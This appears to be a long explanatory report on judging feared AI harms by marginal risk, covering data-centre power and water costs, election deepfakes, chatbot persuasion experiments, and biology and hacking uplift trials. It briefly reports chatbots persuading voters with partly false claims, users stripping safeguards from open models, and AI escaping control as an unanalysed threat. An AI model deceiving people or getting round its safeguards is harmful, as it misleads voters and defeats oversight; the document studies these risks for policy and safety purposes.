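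The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and projected 6.7% to 12% for 2028. Households can't predict their bills from a national share, because prices depend on what it costs to serve the new demand. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year to sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours charges an average of 10 cents each. If a data centre adds 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and serving it costs an extra $50 million a year, the average price falls to about 9.5 cents, because more sales share the fixed costs. If the utility needs new lines and power stations that bring the extra cost to $200 million a year, the price rises to about 10.9 cents.

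A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases. But on the PJM grid, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing enough power stations for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. If households paid 38% of that, roughly their national share of electricity use, each home would pay about $11 a month. The fear that data centres will raise household bills is well founded on that grid. There is much less reason for it where the grid has spare capacity, or where regulators make data centres pay for their own connections.

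**Blackouts.** A grid runs short when demand exceeds the available supply, so demand at the busiest hour matters more than the annual total. The December 2025 auction held by PJM, a US grid operator, secured about 6,600 megawatts less than its reliability target for 2027–28, roughly the demand of 130 data centres of 50 megawatts each. The shortfall leaves a smaller reserve, which makes a blackout in extreme weather more likely but not certain. Data centres can also disrupt the grid by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 of them to switch to backup power at once, leaving grid operators to manage a sudden surplus of 1,500 megawatts.

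A power cut in an American home is still far more likely to be caused by a storm than by a data centre. American customers lost power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, and hurricanes accounted for about 80% of that time. The feared risk from data centres is most plausible on grids where demand is growing faster than supply, and it depends heavily on regulation. A 2025 Texas law, for example, reduces the risk to nearby customers by requiring large new sites to be able to disconnect in an emergency.

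### What opposition stops

On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres. It covers proposed sites of at least 50 megawatts and lasts up to a year, while officials decide how to measure their effects (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). The moratorium is partly a way of gathering evidence. Data centres and other large projects seeking a grid connection in the state total more than 12 gigawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). New York's peak demand in 2025 was about 32 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, but even half of them would strain the system.

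Maine's legislators passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Texas has suspended 17 construction permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas has suspended 17 data center construction permits*, and DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes a de facto pause there. Most restrictions are local. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by August at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

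Individual projects have also failed. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025 after residents objected. The same year, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a project over water and power, and the developer then pursued the site outside the city with air cooling.

The sums are large but hard to interpret. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives a figure for New York, and Zafar's *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide* (2026) gives one for a single quarter. A stalled project may resume or move to another state. Developers also propose the same facility in several places, so adding up the stalled projects overstates the computing capacity the country loses.

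The Politico poll suggests that much of the opposition is about money. At first, 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% at $50. The first $5 reduced support by 14 points and the next $45 by only 11, so many people seem to object to paying anything for somebody else's data centre. A $5 increase is plausible, since it is less than half the rough PJM estimate. The initial level of support is less certain, because Quinnipiac's March poll found only 24% in favour without mentioning a price.

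### Nuclear power and modified crops

Perceived risk has restricted other technologies for decades, including nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight reactors almost immediately and closed the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) calculated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution, since coal plants replaced much of the lost power. Fear was not the only obstacle to nuclear power, though. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

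The European Union approved no new varieties of genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one commercially, a type of maize. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that food from such crops was riskier to eat than other food. The fear that this food was unsafe looks like a false alarm, though some opponents cared more about corporate control of seeds or the use of weedkillers.

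The best-known estimate of the harm from opposing a technology concerns Golden Rice, which was modified to supply vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that its delay in India led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. They assumed that the rice was ready and that opposition held it up. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover replied in 2016 that the plants had performed poorly in field trials, and that much of the delay therefore had nothing to do with activists.

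Data centres, like reactors, are large, visible and easy for a local authority to block, but a town that blocks one doesn't stop its residents from using chatbots, which run elsewhere. Jarvis and colleagues could estimate costs because they knew what replaced nuclear power and roughly how many people coal smoke kills. Nobody has a comparable estimate for a slower build-up of AI, because it would depend on benefits that have yet to appear and dangers that nobody has measured. A safety finding about one AI model may also not apply to its successor a few months later, whereas modified maize stayed much the same while scientists studied it.

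### Trust that is justified

Ipsos attributes Americans' negative views of AI partly to a general distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Other polls are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in the Associated Press poll 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

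Companies often respond by trying to raise trust, but more trust is not always better. Trust is a willingness to rely on something without checking it every time. It is justified if the thing is reliable enough for the purpose and people have evidence that would have been different if it were unreliable. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued for well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. Suppose a chatbot is right 99% of the time about converting recipes and 80% of the time about drug interactions. An advertising campaign that raises trust in all its answers would save cooks a little effort, but it would endanger patients who rely on what the chatbot tells them about drug interactions.

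It is legitimate to correct a mistaken fear, for example by telling someone who avoids chatbots to save water that a shower uses far more water than a chatbot query. Persuasion becomes a problem when the reassuring message would be the same whether or not the danger was real. Independent tests avoid this problem if a product can fail them and the public can see the results. A standard that every company passes would give the public very little information. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

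A data centre developer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It can advertise the jobs it will bring, or it can publish its monthly water readings, sign a contract to pay for its own grid upgrades and agree to be the first to disconnect in a shortage. Those commitments reduce both the assessed and the perceived risk, and residents can check whether the developer keeps them. Some neighbours will still object to the noise or appearance of the site, and evidence about water or electricity does not refute those objections.

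## Measuring what AI adds to an existing harm: election deepfakes

Disinformation is one of the AI harms that most worry both the public and AI researchers. The best-known example is a deepfake of a candidate, meaning a fake image, video or sound recording made with AI. But people doctored photographs and spread lies about politicians long before image generators existed, so a count of deepfakes doesn't show how much harm AI has added. A better measure is marginal risk, the harm with AI minus the harm without it.

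Suppose fakes deceived 1,000 voters in a city, and 300 of them fell for fakes made with AI. If the forgers would have fooled 250 of those 300 with Photoshop instead, AI added 50 deceived voters. If they would have given up without AI, it added all 300. Nobody can observe the same election without AI, so researchers have to estimate how many voters would have been deceived anyway, using earlier elections, the cost of other tools, or experiments.

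### The six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for estimating how much open models, which anyone can download and modify, add to misuse beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. The same procedure can be applied to AI as a whole if the baseline is a world without AI.

| Step | What the analyst does | Applied to election deepfakes |
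|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Says who would do what, and with what resources | A campaign, a foreign agency or a lone prankster fakes a candidate's words to win votes or keep people at home |
| 2. Existing risk | Describes the harm without AI | Misleading edits, impersonators, old footage with false captions |
| 3. Existing defences | Lists what already limits the harm | Reporters, rival campaigns, platform rules, laws on fraudulent calls |
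| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Compares the harm with and without AI | Counts of known fakes, the cost of making them by other means, persuasion experiments |
| 5. Ease of defence | Asks how well new defences could keep up | Labels, detection tools and fast denials |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | States what could overturn the result | Better tools, fakes nobody noticed, damage to trust |

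When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. Those six could not show that open models had made the dangers worse, though the dangers themselves could still be real.

Using the same method, Kapoor and colleagues did find a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images. People could already make them with Photoshop, but open models let people with no skill make them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone, and users can easily remove the models' safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools.

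### The fear before 2024

Nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT and cheap image generators appeared. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects some of the predictions about AI's effect on elections, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk.

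People who feared election deepfakes argued that AI would make fakes cheaper, more convincing and easier to tailor to particular voters. Brookings described a scenario in which someone releases a fake just before polling day, either to keep people from voting or to show a candidate in an invented scene that is hard to debunk.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A Democratic consultant had commissioned the calls and said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

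The wave of deceptive fakes that many people expected did not follow, Michigan Public (2024) reported that December. Government Technology describes an Alan Turing Institute study of more than 100 national elections held since 2023. Researchers at the institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, identified AI interference in 19 of the elections but found no clear sign that it had changed the results from what polls predicted. That comparison could have revealed only a large effect, because polls are often wrong by several points.

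### Seventy-eight known cases

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most direct attempt at step 4. They examined every case in the magazine WIRED's database of known uses of AI in the 2024 elections worldwide. They judged whether each maker intended to deceive and, if so, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor.

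Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela used AI-generated presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. This half also included parody and chatbots that gave wrong answers about voting, so a case could be harmful even if nobody intended to deceive.

Without AI, each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make. One video in the database turned out to use a hired actor and no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe "cheap fakes", which are made with ordinary editing. In one, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Among the false claims that the News Literacy Project documented in the American election, cheap fakes were seven times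 as common as AI-generated content.

The cost estimates are persuasive for a single fake. A campaign that wanted a false Biden recording could have hired an impersonator. The magician who cloned Biden's voice told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, but saving a few hundred dollars on one recording matters little. The saving is much larger for someone who wants 10,000 different recordings, each in a local accent and naming a local polling station. Impersonators would cost $3 million at $300 each, while AI would cost perhaps $10,000. The 2024 cases show little sign that anyone tried this on a large scale.

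A database built from news reports will also miss fakes that circulated in private chat groups or that nobody recognised. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many cases may be missing, though a separate list from the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, contained only 133. They had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were partly assessing their own forecast. Their published analysis of each case lets readers check these judgements.

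### Why it is hard to change votes

Simon and Altay argue that more fakes do harm only if people see them and are persuaded by them, and that both conditions are hard to meet. Voters have limited attention, and during a campaign they already receive more messages than they can absorb. The people who consume most misinformation tend to seek it out because it suits their views. They could already find plenty before AI, and most had already chosen a side.

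Even professional campaigning does little to sway voters. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers removed political adverts from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates.

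This is strong evidence that a flood of fakes could not easily swing a national election. It is weaker evidence about a fake scandal that breaks the night before a vote, because these experiments tested ordinary campaign messages. Experiments also cannot rule out effects large enough to decide a very close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, or less than 0.01%.

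### Chatbots that argue back

In their July 2025 review, Simon and Altay accepted that conversations with chatbots could change people's opinions, but noted that chatbots were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages and that getting voters to talk to one was expensive. Two large studies that December strengthened the case for concern.

In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters discuss an election with a chatbot told to support one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video adverts tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were false.

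In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Conversations with the models were considerably more persuasive than a written message. Models became more persuasive when the researchers trained or instructed them to pack their answers with information, but these changes also tended to make them less accurate.

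The people in these studies had agreed to take part, but most voters would probably not spend ten minutes with a chatbot they knew was designed to win votes for the other side. Suppose that opposition voters making up 1% of the electorate did so anyway, and 10% of them switched. Then 0.1% of all voters would change sides, moving the margin between two candidates by 0.2 percentage points. That would matter only in a close race, and even less if the effect faded before polling day.

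Reaching voters may be getting easier, though. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by American political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. A company or government that secretly instructed a popular chatbot to favour one candidate would already have an audience. Older tools offer nothing close to separate, private conversations with millions of people at once, so we can learn almost nothing about this danger from the 78 cases.

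### Synthetic attack ads in 2026

By 2026 AI-generated attack ads had become routine in American politics. The Wesleyan Media Project found them by following news reports, searching for ads with AI disclaimers, and watching for signs of AI in the ads it already tracks. It had identified 33 by May, 164 by early September and 220 by October (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Spending to promote AI-generated ads reached $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 cycle's total, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

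Even so, $187 million is less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact projected for all political advertising in the cycle. Both AI figures are probably too low, since the researchers can't detect every use of AI. The figures also include ads that merely used AI for some visuals, so they don't measure deception.

Many of the ads came from well-funded political groups working openly, not from the anonymous forgers people had feared in 2024. PolitiFact reported that one group's ads showed a lifelike James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, saying "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Republicans told Axios that such ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones. Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that Democrats mostly avoided them, and that one of Talarico's own ads carried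 the line "Made by humans, not AI".

Talarico won. Javaid's (2026) post-election analysis for NPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, described him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election and reported heavy Republican losses. These results count against any claim that synthetic ads are irresistible, but they don't show that the ads had no effect. He might have won by more without them, and Republicans may have lost for unrelated reasons. To measure what AI adds, a campaign or research group would have to compare an AI attack ad with the conventional attack ad that the same money would have bought, by showing the two versions to randomly chosen voters.

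Covert operations also continued. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets. Some outlets published them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) also describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Chatbots are therefore a poor defence under step 5 for now.

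### Damage to trust

Deepfakes can do harm without changing a vote. If people know that any recording might be false, a politician caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at one of her rallies. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken their own pictures.

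Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

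Warnings about deepfakes can also damage trust. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos and did not help them tell real videos from fake ones. In another experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2024) found that alarming accounts of disinformation, rather than deepfakes specifically, lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy and increased support for restrictions on online speech.

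These studies are good evidence that a warning can have such effects soon after people read it, but not that years of headlines have lowered trust in elections. People have many other reasons to distrust elections, including politicians' false claims that one was stolen. A false alarm about deepfakes would still do harm. Simon and Altay cite an analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, in which people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. A general warning to trust nothing could make people even more sceptical of true news.

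### What the fear produced in law

Legislators acted before the size of the danger was clear. PolitiFact counted 16 states that had passed laws on AI in elections in response to fears about the 2024 election. By late 2025, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports such laws, had counted 28. Some states ban certain deceptive fakes for a period before an election, and others require a label. There is still no federal requirement to label AI in political ads.

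State rules on election deepfakes vary widely. Michigan requires a label only for deceptive uses of AI, while Florida requires one for all uses, according to Marketplace (2024). Texas made it a crime in 2019 to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate, but the law doesn't cover videos published earlier in the campaign.

California went further and lost in court. A 2024 law let people sue over materially deceptive election content and required parody to carry a prominent label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it immediately. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 because it violated the right to free speech. The same month he struck down a second law requiring large platforms to remove or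 label such content, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. In Minnesota, a judge refused on procedural grounds in January 2025 to suspend a ban on election deepfakes, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional.

Labels are easier to defend in court, but they may have little effect. In the research Marketplace describes, people who saw Michigan's label, which calls the content "manipulated", tended to think of video editing rather than AI. The research also suggests that labels can backfire on the candidates who use them, which gives campaigns a reason not to add one voluntarily. Wesleyan's September count found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads.

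The policy researcher Scott Brennen told Jackson (2026) that voters typically don't notice disclaimers. He recommended that lawmakers target deception, whether it comes from AI, Photoshop or an actor. The evidence on marginal risk supports him. If cheap fakes are more common and can deceive people just as well, a law that covers only AI misses most of the deception. A rule against lying about when or where to vote would cover both a faked recording and a printed leaflet, and it would restrict much less political speech than a ban on deceptive content about candidates.

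### Where the subtraction breaks down

It is fairly clear that in the 2024 national elections, AI added little to what forgers could already do and the predicted wave of deceptive fakes was a false alarm. The conclusion is less secure for local races with little news coverage, where Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect. It also doesn't apply to later tools. The 2026 ads show how quickly campaigns can adopt a technology they barely used two years earlier.

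Researchers could make this comparison because doctored political images have a long history. In 1912, concern about retouched photographs led to a bill in Congress that would have made it a crime to alter a person's photograph without consent. Some feared AI harms have no such history. If an AI system escaped human control and caused a disaster, nearly all of the harm would be marginal, because almost none of it would have happened without AI. The subtraction would be trivial, and the hard part would be estimating how likely the disaster was. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis and acknowledged that their framework can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

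The method can also miss a harm that is small in each case but large in total. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries, told Michigan Public that he worried more about "death by a thousand cuts" than about one spectacular fake. Comparing each new AI model with the one before it creates the same problem. If every release increased the harm by 2%, each would look harmless, but the total would double after 35 releases (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2). Analysts can avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the last election before ChatGPT. But as that election recedes, it becomes harder to separate the effect of AI from other changes in politics and the media.

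## Testing whether AI helps attackers: biology and hacking

Very few amateurs have tried to make biological weapons, so researchers have no history to study comparable to the century of doctored photographs they could use to judge election deepfakes. Instead, they run uplift trials, in which some people attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task with AI and others attempt it without AI. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with AI than with other available tools. A trial therefore measures marginal risk directly, though only for one task and one kind of person. Researchers have also run such trials on hacking, where they can compare the results with real attacks.

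### How an uplift trial works

The research group Active Site ran the largest trial in a biology laboratory so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their group's trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

1. They recruited 153 people who resembled the attacker they were worried about, a beginner with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.
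2. They assigned 77 people at random to the internet plus AI models, and 76 to the internet alone. Random assignment means that talent and motivation should differ between the groups only by luck.
3. They set harmless tasks that stand in for stages of making a virus. The volunteers had 39 sessions of four hours to work out how to do them.
4. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group each one came from. The volunteers knew their own group, since there is no placebo for a chatbot.
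5. They compared the two groups' success rates.

The effect size is how much the groups' results differ, and researchers express it in several ways. Suppose 2 of 10 people succeed without AI and 5 of 10 succeed with it. The difference is 30 percentage points, and the ratio of the success rates is 2.5 (50% ÷ 20%). Some researchers instead report the odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. The odds are 5 to 5 with AI and 2 to 8 without, so the odds ratio is 4 (1 ÷ 0.25). When AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates, so it can make the same result sound more impressive.

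Luck could easily produce a 2.5-fold improvement in groups this small. If AI made no difference and seven of the twenty people were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put five or more of the seven in the AI group about 17% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%, so they would report "no significant difference".

Suppose AI really raises the success rate from 20% to 50%. A trial with ten people in each group would reach significance only about one time in four. With 50 in each group, it would do so about nine times in ten. This probability is called the trial's power. A trial with low power can easily miss a real effect, so the confidence interval (the range of effects that the data leave plausible) is often more informative than whether the result is significant.

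### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

The first trials assessed what people wrote and did not test whether they could make a weapon. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Twelve teams planned an attack, some with the chatbots of the time and some without, and experts scored the plans for feasibility. The two groups' average scores were statistically indistinguishable and none of the plans was viable, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. With twelve teams, the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

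OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 the same month, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the company reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. It had compared the groups on several measures, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. With ten unrelated measures and no real effect, that chance is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). OpenAI therefore applied a stricter threshold for significance. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the result would have been significant without that correction. The trial is better read as weak evidence of a small gain than as evidence of no gain.

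These two trials support the view that the chatbots of 2023 gave would-be attackers little help with planning, but today's models are several generations newer.

By May 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME that people using Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than people using Google or earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

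Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make the model harder to steal and harder to use for catastrophic harm. Anthropic called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. This reversed the burden of proof from 2024, when the question had been whether anyone could show that chatbots helped.

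### From the screen to the laboratory

The Active Site trial tested Opus 4 and other models of its generation, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and practised forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

So few people succeeded that the trial had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

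Some smaller results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

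The gains were much larger when beginners worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems and found that access to mid-2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Beginners with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that AI turns beginners into experts.

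*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests, based on the two trials together, that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

But some of the failures in the laboratory began with the models, which often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the volunteers' notebooks and chat logs. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used the right materials with the right method, which puts the success rate at the practical stage as high as 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models'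 mistakes.

That weakens the claim that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But the 29 who got the first stage right may have been more capable than the rest, so it doesn't prove that beginners with a 2026 model would succeed 41% of the time.

To test Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write a protocol for a difficult but published laboratory procedure. Graders checked for 18 errors, any one of which would ruin it. Anthropic reports that the 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people using its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that Anthropic had set as its mark of notable capability.

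An earlier group of ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. The earlier group had four days instead of three, and the extra day or luck could explain its better result. The groups are too small for a difference of one error to mean much.

Across these trials, the gains are clearest where people had to write or calculate something.

| Published | Models tested | Participants | Task | Result |
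|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Chatbots of 2023 | 12 teams | Write an attack plan | No detectable difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | GPT-4 | 100 | Answer questions in writing | Mild, inconclusive gain |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Write an acquisition plan | Clear gain |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Mid-2025 models | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
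| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Mid-2025 models | 57 | Solve problems on a computer | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 | 28 | Write a laboratory protocol | Fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview, no complete protocol |

### What else an attacker needs

Even someone who passed every test would be a long way from an attack. Active Site's volunteers had a stocked laboratory and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would also need materials, a place to work, the intention to kill and enough secrecy to avoid arrest.

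An attacker has to get past every one of these barriers, so the chances of passing each one multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that one would-be attacker in ten can get the materials, one in twenty of those succeeds in the laboratory, and half of those escape detection. Then 1 in 400 would-be attackers gets through. If AI tripled the success rate in the laboratory and changed nothing else, 3 in 400 would. The other barriers would keep the total low, but it would still triple. AI could also encourage more people to try.

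Researchers disagree about how much protection a lack of skill provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue that people can learn basic techniques within days or weeks, and that the simplest route to misuse requires little beyond these. They say that only the judgement to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years to develop. They draw on long laboratory experience, but the Active Site result fits poorly with their argument. After eight weeks of practice, 94% of the volunteers had not completed the core tasks, though some had been following bad advice.

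Forecasters have tried to estimate how a trial result would change the overall danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. A smaller increase in outbreak risk than in uplift makes sense if beginners would cause only some of those outbreaks. The estimate is still a judgement about an event with almost no track record.

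Intent is the hardest part to study, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask the same question. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. It blocked the conversations (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The requests in cases like these don't necessarily show what people meant to do with the answers.

### Trials go out of date

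The strongest objection to taking comfort from the Active Site result is that the models have changed. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a post for the testing organisation METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The results appeared six months after it ended. Anthropic's assessments have grown less reassuring too. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

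An outdated negative result doesn't show that 2026 models help beginners in the laboratory. The best way to find out is to repeat the trial with those models. Active Site has made that easier by establishing how beginners do with the internet alone, which specialists had disagreed about. If the AI group's success rate rose to 20% or more while the internet group stayed near 7%, the fear would have much firmer support. If both stayed near 7% in a larger trial, lack of skill would seem to be a bigger barrier than SecureBio's scientists think.

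METR's post proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and the post says that skilled staff are harder to find than money. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since effective filters take months to develop.

### Hacking, where attacks leave a record

Hacking is easier to study because attacks are common and victims often discover them. But attack records lack a comparison group, which trials can provide. RAND ran a trial for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 people and models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI produced mostly insignificant gains in completing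 a whole attack. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among beginners and 5 points among technical people. Almost everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

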